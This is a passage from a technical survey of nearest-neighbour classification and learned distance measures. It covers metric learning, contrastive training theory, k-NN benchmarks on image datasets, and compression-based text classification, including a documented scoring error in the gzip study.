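M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

The corresponding squared distance, (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), equals the average of (∇f(x_i) · (x − x′))² over the points x_i. This is roughly the average squared change in the prediction when an input moves from x_i by x − x′. If f approximates η, M gives a simplified version of the label-induced distance, with the same weights everywhere. In the four-point example, the least-squares fit is f(x) = signal, whose gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so M removes the noise feature in one step.

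A recursive feature machine computes M, refits the predictor with the resulting measure of similarity, and repeats. The kernel machine that learned modular addition worked this way.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where f is linear. Each round fits a regression to the transformed inputs Bx, with a penalty λ on large weights. If F is the resulting predictor on the original inputs, the next transformation is B = (FᵀF + εI)^(1/4), where ε is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. Cheng and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the target is a linear function of a few directions plus noise. With unlimited data, the first update finds exactly those directions, and later updates only adjust their weights. For example, with λ = 0.1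 and ε = 0.0001, the first update multiplies a relevant direction of strength 1 by about 0.95 and every irrelevant direction by 0.1. A difference along an irrelevant direction then counts about one ninetieth as much in the squared distance as an equal difference along the relevant one.

With n examples and d features, the error in B is of order √(d/n) and does not build up from round to round, even though every round reuses the same data. Ignoring constants, 100 examples per feature reduce it to about 0.1. For a fixed error, the number of examples needed grows linearly with d, rather than exponentially as in the worst-case bounds for Lipschitz labels, because a linear target is a much stronger assumption. If the label is the parity of two random bits, the best linear predictor is constant and its gradient is zero, so the linear version of the method learns nothing.

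### Contrastive training

Contrastive training needs pairs of related inputs instead of labels. A pair might be two altered copies of one photograph, two neighbouring sentences or two frames from the same moment of a video. The encoder f learns to place each input x near its partner x⁺ and away from other inputs x₁⁻, …, x_m⁻ drawn at random. A common objective, InfoNCE, minimises the average of

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x_i⁻)/τ)) ].

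The vectors usually have length 1, so f(x)·f(x⁺) is their cosine similarity. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 0.5 and one random input, a cosine of 0.8 with the partner and 0.2 with the random input gives a loss of 0.26. Swapping the two cosines raises the loss to 1.46.

The fraction has the same form as p_ij in neighbourhood components analysis, with a partner in place of the examples that share a label. Goldberger and colleagues had already tried such a version, pairing photographs of different people after giving both faces nearly the same rotation and size. They trained a small network to map each face to two numbers, and it arranged the faces in polar coordinates by orientation and size. The linear map trained on people's identities had instead grouped photographs of the same person. Both maps took faces as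 input, and the choice of which faces belonged together determined the distance.

### When contrastive training finds the right structure

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that the data come from hidden classes. The two members of a pair are independent draws from the same class, and the random input comes from a class chosen independently. Later tasks ask the learner to distinguish some of these same classes. Under these assumptions, a low contrastive loss guarantees a low classification loss on average over such tasks. With one random input per pair, the proof takes three steps:

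1. The contrastive loss is a convex function of f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)). Replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) with the average vectors of their classes can only lower the expected loss.
2. If the two classes differ, what remains is the loss of a classifier that compares x with the two class averages.
3. If the two classes are the same, the averages cancel and the loss is 1. This happens with some probability q.

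With unlimited pairs, this gives

classification loss ≤ (contrastive loss − q) / (1 − q).

With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.28 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.2. The contrastive loss cannot fall below q. It may stay well above q if the vectors within a class are spread out, and then the guarantee is weak.

Two altered copies of one dog photograph show the same dog against the same background, so they are not independent draws from the class "dog". An encoder could match them by details unrelated to the class. The guarantee also applies to a classifier based on class averages, and k-NN may do worse. If the classes differ along one direction and the vectors vary widely in many others, the averages can separate the classes even when a query's nearest neighbour is often from the wrong class.

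Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, reach a conclusion that applies more directly to k-NN, under stronger assumptions. They assume that each input is x = g(z), where the hidden variable z is uniformly distributed on a sphere and g is one-to-one. The partner's hidden variable z̃ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density proportional to exp(κz·z̃), so it is usually close to z and equally likely in every direction around it. They also assume that the encoder is flexible enough and reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited number of random inputs.

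The InfoNCE loss then measures how well the encoder's similarities reproduce the true distribution of partners. At the minimum they reproduce it exactly, so f(x)·f(x̃) is proportional to z·z̃ for every pair. The encoder therefore recovers z up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. None of these changes the order of distances, so a query has the same nearest neighbours under f as it would under z.

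Zimmermann and colleagues ran experiments with ten-dimensional hidden variables and a random neural network as g. A linear function of the contrastive encoder's representation explained 99.4 per cent of the variation in z, compared with 67 per cent for the raw inputs and 99.7 per cent for an encoder trained on the true values of z. The contrastive encoder still scored 98 per cent or more in most tests with other distributions for z or the partners. A high score does not rule out a representation that stretches some directions of z, which could change the neighbours. The encoder failed to recover z when the hidden variables were more tightly concentrated than the partners were around each other, because partners then looked no more alike than random inputs.

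The film service described earlier does not satisfy these assumptions because one taste can produce many different lists. Two lists by the same user, treated as a pair, share the taste but not the random choice of titles. The assumptions of Arora and colleagues fit this case better, with genres as the hidden classes.

The two groups also disagree about the number of random inputs. Arora and colleagues' analysis suggests that too many can hurt, because more of them come from the same class as x. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that most experiments do not show this, though they acknowledge some later evidence for it.

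### The error of k-NN on learned features

Once an encoder exists, the error of k-NN depends on how much label information the encoder keeps and how smoothly the labels vary with the new distance. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, combine these in one bound. Let f map inputs to d-dimensional vectors, and let g be any function with Lipschitz constant L_g that tries to predict η(x) from f(x). Its average squared error is ℓ. For two labels and bounded data, the expected error of k-NN on f(x) exceeds the Bayes error of the raw input by at most the order of

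1/√k + L_g (k/n)^(1/d) + ℓ^(1/4).

The first term reflects label noise and the second reflects distant neighbours, as in the earlier bounds. The encoder adds the last term, which more labelled data does not reduce. On the raw input the last term disappears, but the second then contains the raw input's number of dimensions and Lipschitz constant. With a million examples and k = 100, (k/n)^(1/d) is 0.99 for 784 pixels, 0.40 for ten dimensions and 0.01 for two. The encoder f(x) = η(x) is unattainable, but it would make d and L_g both 1 and ℓ zero, which gives the label-induced distance.

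Rimanic and colleagues call a transformation safe if it does not raise the Bayes error, and prove that any increase is at most 2√ℓ. An encoder with ℓ = 0.0001 raises the Bayes error by at most 0.02, but adds a term of order 0.1 to the k-NN bound. That k-NN bound applies only to an encoder fixed before the labelled examples arrive, not to one trained on them.

They tested the idea with 30 transformations on three image and three text data sets. The number of dimensions predicted the error of 1-NN poorly. The squared error of a logistic regression on the features, which stands in for ℓ, predicted it well on images. On text, the prediction improved when they also included the size of the regression's weights, which limits L_g. Among transformations with similar squared errors, those with smaller weights generally gave 1-NN a lower error. Weight size can mislead, though, because multiplying every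 feature vector by ten allows weights ten times smaller without changing any neighbour.

### Neural networks as metric learners

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) says that learning a similarity measure is a large part of what distinguishes neural networks from most other models. A typical model predicts with a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, whereas a network also learns the functions. Wilson's example is predicting which way a face is turned. Two pictures of faces turned at the same angle can be far apart in pixel distance, but a network trained on this task can give them similar representations.

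The distance a network learns can also vary across the input space. If J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder at x, the squared distance between the representations of x and a nearby x′ is about ‖J(x)(x − x′)‖². Neighbourhood components analysis uses one matrix A for all inputs, but J(x) can give a feature a large weight in one region and none in another. Wilson points out that other models, including kernel methods, can also learn similarity measures.

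Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, tested how closely neural networks behave like nearest-neighbour classifiers. They trained three kinds of network on three image data sets and ran k-NN with k = 30 on the last layer before the output. k-NN and the networks had about the same accuracy, and for the deepest network the two assigned the same class to nearly every test image. Cohen and colleagues take this as support for the conjecture that a network learns a new metric space and then in effect looks up the nearest training examples.

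The agreement between k-NN and the network shows that these networks learned a distance on which k-NN does well, but not that they work by comparing examples. Logistic regression and support vector machines on the same layer also matched the network's answers very closely. When an encoder separates the classes well, almost any reasonable rule gives the same labels. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on random labels, k-NN and the network matched on the training data but diverged on new images. Much the same happened when they made a network overfit real labels.

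Wilson argues that a network can predict a rotation of 60 degrees after seeing only distant angles. If every stored angle is below 45 degrees, k-NN cannot predict 60 under any distance, because it can only return stored labels or averages of them.

### What a learned distance discards

A distance that ignores differences irrelevant to one task may ignore differences that matter for another. Baxter's environment of functions ax² is an extreme case. Its canonical measure puts x and −x at distance zero, which does no harm on any task in the environment. If a new task is to tell whether x is positive, and the inputs are spread evenly around zero, k-NN with this distance errs half the time, however many examples it has. Similarly, the face network trained on pairs with the same rotation would be a poor basis for recognising people.

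The choice of altered copies has the same effect in contrastive training. If every photograph's partner is a copy with different colours, the encoder can lower its loss by ignoring colour. That helps it recognise a chair but not tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. Training on labels can also discard information, because a classifier can learn to separate dogs from cats without keeping the breed. The loss of information is not always severe. In the Kanji experiment, features learned from 400 characters still distinguished most of the others. The new characters were made of the same kinds of strokes, so the old and new tasks depended on similar features.

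The inputs can change even if the task stays the same. Rimanic and colleagues describe an encoder that records only whether a point lies outside a circle. This encoder does not raise the Bayes error when the circle separates the two labels, but it does on a second data set where both labels occur inside the circle. They prove that if an encoder does not raise the Bayes error on one distribution, it raises the error by at most 0.1 on any other that is close enough. By their formula, this requires a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, below about 0.002 bits, so the guarantee covers only very small changes.

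Keeping the raw input alongside the representation loses no information, because the pair (x, f(x)) contains x. But distances between such pairs again include all the irrelevant differences in the raw input. If those differences carry much weight, k-NN needs as many examples as before. If they carry little, information that f discarded can affect the choice of neighbours only when enough examples agree closely on f(x).

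## Experiments on images that change only the distance

An experimenter can measure how much the distance matters by replacing it, keeping the labelled images, the test images and the k-NN vote the same, and comparing the accuracy before and after. Both distances are computed from the same pixels, so any gain in accuracy comes from better neighbours, not from extra information about the test image. Researchers have run this experiment on small photographs, handwritten digits and large photo collections.

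### Pixel distance on photographs

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplane, dog and ship. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. According to *First Approaches for Image Classification*, lecture notes adapted from a Stanford course, 1-NN labels 35.4 per cent of the test photographs correctly with Euclidean distance and 38.6 per cent with the sum of absolute differences. Guessing would score 10 per cent, and people score about 94 per cent.

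Pixel distance therefore carries some information about the class, but mostly through background and colour. The notes show a horse's head on a black background whose nearest neighbour is a red car, and a dog that lies close to a frog because both are on white. The background has this effect because it can supply most of the terms in the squared distance, such as 2,304 of the 3,072 when an object fills a quarter of the picture. If two backgrounds then differ by 0.2 at every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the objects must differ by about 0.35 at every value to contribute as much.

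The two pixel distances can rank the same pictures differently. Suppose one stored picture differs from the query by 1 at ten values, and another differs by 0.2 at a hundred values. The sums of absolute differences are 10 and 20, so the first picture is nearer. The Euclidean distances are about 3.2 and 2, so the second is nearer. On CIFAR-10, the choice of distance changes accuracy by about three percentage points, which is much smaller than the gap between nearest-neighbour accuracy on pixels and human accuracy.

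### What a one-pixel shift does

*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) shows a portrait beside three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted. All three copies are equally far from the original in pixel distance, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

Shifting a picture by one pixel replaces each value with the value next to it, so the squared distance to the original is the sum of squared differences between adjacent pixels. If pixel values have variance σ² and adjacent pixels have correlation ρ, each term averages 2σ²(1 − ρ). For two unrelated pictures with the same average brightness and variance, each term averages 2σ². The shifted copy is therefore about √(1 − ρ) times as far from the original as an unrelated picture is. This is about 22 per cent when ρ = 0.95, as in a smooth scene, and 71 per cent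 when ρ = 0.5, as in fine texture. For a larger shift, the distance depends on the correlation between pixels that are farther apart, which is usually lower.

The one-pixel-wide white line from the first section is an extreme case because adjacent pixels across it differ sharply in value. If the line is three pixels wide and 20 tall, a one-pixel shift still changes 40 pixels, but erasing the line now changes 60, so the shifted line is closer to the original than a blank picture is. Pixel distance can therefore tolerate shifts that are small compared with the width of the shapes. Two photographs of different horses differ by much more than such a shift, since position, size, pose and lighting all vary together.

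### Handwritten digits and hand-built distances

k-NN with Euclidean distance on raw pixels does far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner reported an error of 5.0 per cent on it. The error on CIFAR-10 is about 65 per cent, although the number of stored examples is similar.

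MNIST's preprocessing had already removed much of the variation that makes pixel distance unreliable. It scaled every digit to fit the same box and centred it by its centre of mass. The background is uniform, there is no colour, and most strokes are several pixels wide. Straightening slanted digits as well cut the k-NN error to 2.4 per cent, still using Euclidean distance.

Tangent distance, which Simard, LeCun and Denker introduced in 1993, builds tolerance for such variation into the comparison itself. Small shifts, rotations, changes of size and changes of stroke thickness move an image along a curved surface in pixel space. The method approximates this surface near each image by a flat one and measures the gap between the two flat surfaces:

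d(x, y) = min over a, b of ‖(x + T_x a) − (y + T_y b)‖.

The columns of T_x describe how the pixels of x change under each small transformation, and the vector a gives the amount of each. Finding the best a and b is an ordinary least-squares problem. On MNIST digits reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, LeCun and colleagues measured an error of 1.1 per cent with this distance.

*Shape Matching and Object Recognition Using Shape Contexts* (Belongie, Malik and Puzicha, 2002) describes a method that compares outlines instead of pixels. The method samples points along the edges of a digit and records, for each point, how the other points are spread around it by direction and distance. It pairs points that have similar records in two digits, bends one digit to fit the other, and computes a distance from the remaining mismatch and the amount of bending.

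| Distance on MNIST | Stored examples | k-NN error, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean on pixels | 60,000 | 5.0 |
| Euclidean after straightening the slant | 60,000 | 2.4 |
| Tangent distance, 16 by 16 pixels | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| Shape contexts | 20,000 | 0.63 |

The gain from shape contexts came from what the designers knew about handwriting. It cannot have come from more data, because the method made about an eighth as many errors with a third as many stored digits.

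That knowledge is hard to extend to photographs. A few kinds of small transformation can turn one handwritten 7 into another, but they can't turn a poodle into a greyhound. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues, 2025) reports that k-NN reaches only 3.08 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with SIFT, a widely used hand-built description of images based on the directions of local edges.

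### How researchers test learned features

ImageNet-1K, the standard test for learned features, has about 1.3 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, so guessing scores 0.1 per cent. Researchers take an encoder whose weights they no longer change, called a frozen encoder, and run k-NN on its output vectors. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Resize each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, and keep the central square of 224 by 224.
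2. Compute the encoder's vector for every training and validation photograph.
3. For each validation photograph, find the k training photographs with the highest cosine similarity.
4. Give each of them a vote for its own label with weight exp(s/τ), where s is its cosine similarity and τ is a temperature, as in InfoNCE.
5. Repeat this for a few values of k and report the best accuracy.

The evaluation code published with DINO, an image encoder from 2021, sets τ to 0.07 and tries k = 10, 20, 100 and 200. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) instead uses an unweighted vote and the better of k = 10 and k = 20.

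For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same nearest neighbours, because the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity. But the weighted vote depends on the similarity values as well as their order. At τ = 0.07, a neighbour with similarity 0.8 has about 17 times the weight of one with similarity 0.6. A large k does less harm under this rule because distant neighbours have little weight.

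Choosing k on the validation photographs slightly favours the method. The effect is small with four candidates and 50,000 photographs, but it grows with the number of settings tried. In *Masked Swingers*, Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026) tune both k and the temperature for every encoder and data set, and also report the better of two kinds of output vector.

The usual comparison for k-NN is a linear classifier on the same frozen features. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Its weights are learned from the labels, so it can ignore features that do not help, whereas k-NN uses the distance unchanged.

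### Results on ImageNet

The encoders below are vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. They were trained without class labels. MAE, the masked autoencoder, hides most of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image, much as in contrastive training, and to predict features of hidden patches. CODI (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) modifies the training targets of DINOv2. For *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained the MAE and DINOv3 encoders in the table from scratch.

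| Encoder (large size) | Images used to train it | k-NN accuracy | Linear accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet-1K | 31.4 | 60.3 | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | ImageNet-1K | 80.4 | 81.6 | Dai and colleagues |
| CODI | ImageNet-1K | 81.2 | 82.6 | Dai and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet-1K | 82.2 | 83.4 | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues |
| DINOv2, distilled from a larger model | 142 million images | 83.8 | 85.9 | Dai and colleagues |

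On the DINO features and on CODI, k-NN comes within about two points of the linear classifier. Photographs of the same class are already close together, so learning weights from the labels adds little. On MAE features the gap is 29 points. The vectors contain much of the information needed to name the object, but other differences contribute more to the distance. This fits MAE's task of reconstructing missing pixels, which requires the encoder to keep details of colour and texture that do not affect the class.

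k-NN accuracy and linear accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Fuller and colleagues changed MAE so that the summary of one altered copy of an image helps to reconstruct another copy. After 800 passes through the data, with the same images and the same computation, k-NN accuracy was 4.2 points higher than MAE's, but linear accuracy was lower, at 63.9 per cent against 65.0.

k-NN sometimes wins outright. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, tested a vision transformer trained with class labels and measured 77.3 per cent for k-NN and 75.7 per cent for a new linear classifier on its features. Averaging the two classifiers' predicted probabilities gave 77.5 per cent.

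The highest k-NN figures from 2026 come from encoders with much larger training sets. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, report 86.6 per cent for C-RADIOv4-H, which learned to imitate the features of three other models, and 86.4 per cent for one of those models, SigLIP2-g. They give no linear figures. A larger encoder does not necessarily provide a better distance. The largest DINOv3 model, with 6.7 billion weights, reached 85.4 per cent, while a version one eighth its size reached 85.8 per cent.

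Small differences in accuracy between publications mean little. Jia and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both tested three encoders (DINO and SwAV with the ResNet-50 architecture, and a mid-sized vision transformer trained with MoCo v3), and their k-NN accuracies differ by one to three points. Their linear accuracies differ by 8 to 16 points, probably because a linear classifier has to be trained and its accuracy depends on how well that goes. k-NN accuracies can also differ widely. For a small transformer trained with MoCo v3, one group reports 69.0 per cent and the other 32.2 per cent.

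### Which assumption fails for pixels

Pixel distance might fail because labels change too abruptly between similar pictures, because the stored pictures are too sparse, or because the metric ranks them by the wrong differences. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested the first possibility by searching for the closest pairs of pictures with different labels, measuring distance as the largest difference at any single pixel value.

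| Data set | Closest training pair with different labels | Closest test and training pair with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these gaps are clearly visible differences. The separation holds except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures, including three duplicate pairs and two noisy pictures in Restricted ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 training set, pictures labelled 0 are at least 0.212 away from pictures labelled 1, so the labels are Lipschitz with c of about 4.7.

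Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes are separated in this way, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that small changes to the input cannot fool. For two classes, it takes the sign of

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r,

where 2r is the gap between the classes. By the triangle inequality, each of the two distances changes by at most ‖x − x′‖ when x moves to x′, so f has Lipschitz constant 1/r. A picture in the positive class is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so f is at least 1 there. Moving the picture by less than r therefore cannot change the sign.

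This classifier resembles 1-NN, but it measures the distance to every possible picture in a class rather than only the training pictures. Yang and colleagues note that the two are the same only with unlimited data or fully known classes. If every test picture in CIFAR-10 had a training picture within 0.22, 1-NN with the maximum-difference distance would make no mistakes. The measured separation does not show how often a test picture has a training picture that close. Separation is also a mild requirement, since two pictures meet it if they differ enough at just one of 3,072 values.

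*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a learner may not be able to find an accurate and robust classifier from data, even when one exists. In its constructed example, the label can be predicted from one fragile feature, which is easy to learn. The features that survive small changes also determine the label, but through an unknown rule. If that rule can be anything, learning it runs into the same problem as the arbitrary grid labellings described earlier.

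The second possibility, sparse data, depends on how many directions pictures vary in. Pope and colleagues, in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), estimated this number from the distances between each picture and its nearest neighbours. If T_j is the distance to the jth neighbour, then in d dimensions the average of ln(T_k/T_j) over the neighbours nearer than the kth is about 1/d. For ImageNet, their estimates of d ranged from 26 to 43, depending on k, although each picture has 150,528 pixel values. At d = 43, the nearer neighbours are on average about 2 per cent closer than the kth. Pope and colleagues also found that classifiers needed more examples as the intrinsic dimension rose, while the number of pixels made little difference.

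These estimates depend on the method. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a diffusion model to estimate dimension, and gives about 97 for MNIST at full size and about 30 at 12 by 12 pixels. The full-size figure is higher than the neighbour-based estimate for ImageNet photographs. Pixel k-NN nevertheless works well on digits, so high dimension alone cannot explain why it fails on photographs. Digits may vary in many directions, but most of that variation is too small to move a 3 into the region of the 8s.

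In *80 Million Tiny Images* (2008), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman tested whether more data would help. They collected 79 million colour pictures by searching the web for about 75,000 nouns, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a relabelled sample of this collection. They compared pictures by squared pixel differences after evening out brightness and contrast, and also tried versions that allowed small shifts and distortions. As the collection grew from thousands of pictures to tens of millions, the nearest neighbours more often showed the same kinds of objects and scenes as the picture being classified, and votes among them became more accurate. For people, who appear in many of the pictures, the results were comparable to those of specialised detectors.

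The experiment confirms that pixel distance on photographs works better with more data, and it fits the expectation that the improvement is slow. Going from 50,000 pictures to 79 million multiplies the data by about 1,600. If the data were evenly spread, this would bring the nearest neighbour only about 25 per cent closer for pictures that vary in 26 dimensions, and 16 per cent closer for pictures that vary in 43. In two dimensions, the distance would shrink by a factor of 40.

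Sparse data and a poor metric are therefore the same problem here. The labels do not change abruptly, but 50,000 photographs are too few under pixel distance because a neighbour is informative only if its background, lighting and position all match. The same number may be plenty under a distance that ignores those differences.

### Separating a better distance from more images

Comparing pixel k-NN with k-NN on a learned encoder often changes the amount of data as well as the distance, because many encoders were trained on photographs that pixel k-NN does not use. The DINOv2 encoder with 83.8 per cent k-NN accuracy was trained on 142 million images, about a hundred times the number of stored examples.

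Encoders trained on ImageNet-1K alone avoid this problem, because k-NN stores the same photographs that shaped the distance. DINOv2 still reaches 80.4 per cent when trained this way. The version trained on 142 million images scores 3.4 points higher, because of both the extra images and the larger model it learned to imitate. Most of the improvement over hand-built features therefore requires no additional photographs.

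In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) varied the training task while keeping the ImageNet photographs and the network architecture fixed. They then ran k-NN with k = 10 on the resulting features.

| Training task | k-NN accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching two large and eight small crops of each image, and predicting hidden patches | 80.4 |
| Matching two large and eight small crops | 79.1 |
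| Matching two large crops | 72.4 |
| Predicting hidden patches only | 1.8 |

All four encoders learned from the same photographs, so the number of photographs cannot explain the range of almost 79 points. The lowest figure is close to the 1.84 per cent that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured for a network with random weights. Training an encoder to match crops teaches it to ignore differences in position, scale and colour.

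The crops are arguably extra data, so a fairer test would let pixel k-NN store altered copies too. Covering every shift of up to four pixels in each direction takes 81 copies of each photograph, and adding changes of scale and colour multiplies that number. These copies would help with shifts but would not help match one dog to another in a different pose. People also influenced the encoders indirectly. According to Sunagad and colleagues, classification accuracy is the standard score for judging these training methods, so the methods still in use are partly those that suit ImageNet's labels.

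Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the encoder, a small vision transformer, without any real photographs. It learned to match crops of abstract patterns generated by short graphics programs. They then stored its vectors for real labelled photographs and ran k-NN as usual, so the system's only information about real objects came from the stored examples.

| Source of the distance | ImageNet | Flowers (102 species) | Birds (200 species) |
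|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 1.8 | 11.2 | 1.9 |
| Best abstract patterns | 37.9 | 75.2 | 27.1 |
| Places, a collection of photographs of scenes | 47.3 | 59.5 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 68.9 | 83.4 | 55.2 |

Training an encoder on the abstract patterns raised k-NN accuracy on ImageNet from 1.8 to 37.9 per cent without any extra photographs. Real photographs added another 31 points when they came from ImageNet, but only about nine when they showed scenes. On flowers and birds, the encoder trained on scenes did worse than the one trained on abstract patterns. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that it had used its capacity for associations between parts of scenes, which help little in telling species apart.

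They also examined the limitations of the abstract patterns. Their encoder misclassified a photograph of a weighing scale after representing its metal body, dial and hand as three unrelated things. The nearest stored photograph had similar-looking regions but belonged to another class. The abstract patterns could not have taught the encoder that a dial and its hand are parts of one object, whereas crops of real photographs often show such parts together.

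## Tests on sentences

Changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning, whereas changing one pixel of a photograph almost never changes what it shows. Even when k-NN on text overcomes the difficulty of finding enough close examples, a very close one may therefore have the opposite label.

### Why raw text distance is a poor guide to meaning

Shared words are neither necessary nor sufficient for shared meaning. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are different questions made up of the same words. "I enjoyed the movie" and "The film was good" express much the same opinion, though the only word they share is "the".

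A single word can also reverse a label. Adding "not" to "The film was good" turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, but moves the sentence a word-count distance of only 1. The distance from "The film was good" to "I enjoyed the movie" is √6, or about 2.4, so 1-NN would give "The film was good" the label of its negation. As with parity, a Lipschitz condition with c = 1 does not rule out such reversals, but most one-word changes to a sentence leave its label unchanged. Adding "really" instead of "not" also moves the sentence by 1, so the distance does not distinguish changes that reverse the label from those that don't.

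The number of possible sentences is also far too large for any collection to cover. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 strings of ten words. If a collection held a billion of them, picked at random, the closest one to a new string would typically match it in only two of the ten positions. Real sentences have closer neighbours than this because they follow grammar and reuse common phrases, but the shared words are often uninformative, such as "the" and "was".

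### Topic classification with a file compressor

Raw text distance works best when the label is a topic. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, combined k-NN with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. When gzip meets a string of characters that has already occurred in roughly the last 32 kilobytes, it stores a short pointer to the earlier copy. Two texts with many strings in common therefore take up less space when compressed together. If two texts compress to a and b bytes separately, where a is the smaller number, and to t bytes when joined, the distance between them is

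(t − a) / b.

Suppose two articles compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they share many phrases and compress to 150 bytes together, the distance is 50/120, or about 0.42. If they share almost nothing and compress to 215 bytes together, it is about 0.96. In one of the paper's examples, a news item about a Japanese company's flying microrobot is closer to an item about a tiny flying robot unveiled in Japan than to one about the swimmer Michael Phelps, because the compressor can reuse "Japan", "flying" and "robot".

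Jiang and colleagues reported that compression reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics. BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further on the same items, scored 94.4 per cent. They also reported that compression beat BERT on five collections unlike BERT's pretraining text, including news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili.

These figures were too high because of how the code scored ties. With k = 2, there is a tie whenever the two neighbours have different labels, and the code counted it as correct if either label was right. It therefore measured how often at least one of the two nearest examples was right, but a classifier in use has to break ties without access to the correct label. Sinai (2023) credits Ken Schutte with raising the problem. If a coin toss settles each tie, the expected accuracy is the average of the accuracies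 of the nearest and second-nearest examples, so k = 2 usually does slightly worse than 1-NN.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores. He also tested a simpler distance that looks only at which words occur in each text:

d(x, y) = 1 − (number of words in both texts) / (number of words in either text).

The table gives accuracy in per cent. R8 and R52 contain Reuters news items in 8 and 52 categories, Ohsumed contains medical abstracts in 23 categories, and 20News contains messages from 20 discussion groups.

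| Data set | Compression, original scoring | Compression, 1-NN | Shared words, 1-NN | Linear classifier trained on words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R8 | 95.4 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| R52 | 89.2 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 96.0 |
| 20News | 68.5 | 60.7 | 61.9 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| Ohsumed | 48.4 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 68.1 | 74.1 |
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 88.9 | 83.8 |
| Kirundi news | 90.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 87.9 |
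| Swahili news | 92.7 | 85.0 | 84.1 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| Mean | 82.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 88.1 |

After the correction, compression no longer beats BERT on any of the three African-language collections. Opitz excluded a fourth collection, in Filipino, from the mean because its training and test sets appeared to be identical, which would mean 1-NN only had to match each test text to its own copy.

Shared words did slightly better than compression on six of the seven data sets and were much faster to compare. On DBpedia, a large collection of encyclopedia entries, classifying the test set from 100 examples per class took about five minutes with shared words and nearly 16 hours with compression. But the survey *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) cites earlier work by Delany and Bridge in which compression gave k-NN higher accuracy than distances on word counts. The better method may depend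 on the texts and on how one counts the words.

### Why topics suit word overlap

Topic labels depend on vocabulary. An article about a trial contains words such as "court" and "judge" whoever wins, and negating one of its sentences does not change its topic. Opitz's distance even discards every word of three letters or fewer, including "no" and "not". When he kept these words, accuracy on four news collections changed by less than half a percentage point.

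Even when classifying by topic, k-NN uses only part of the information in the words. The linear classifier, which learns a weight for each word in each topic, averages 11 points more than 1-NN on shared words. Part of that advantage comes from word frequencies, but when Opitz gave the classifier only the presence or absence of each word, it still scored 79.9 per cent on 20News, against 61.9 for 1-NN. The distance gives every word the same weight, so common words can outweigh the few that identify the topic.

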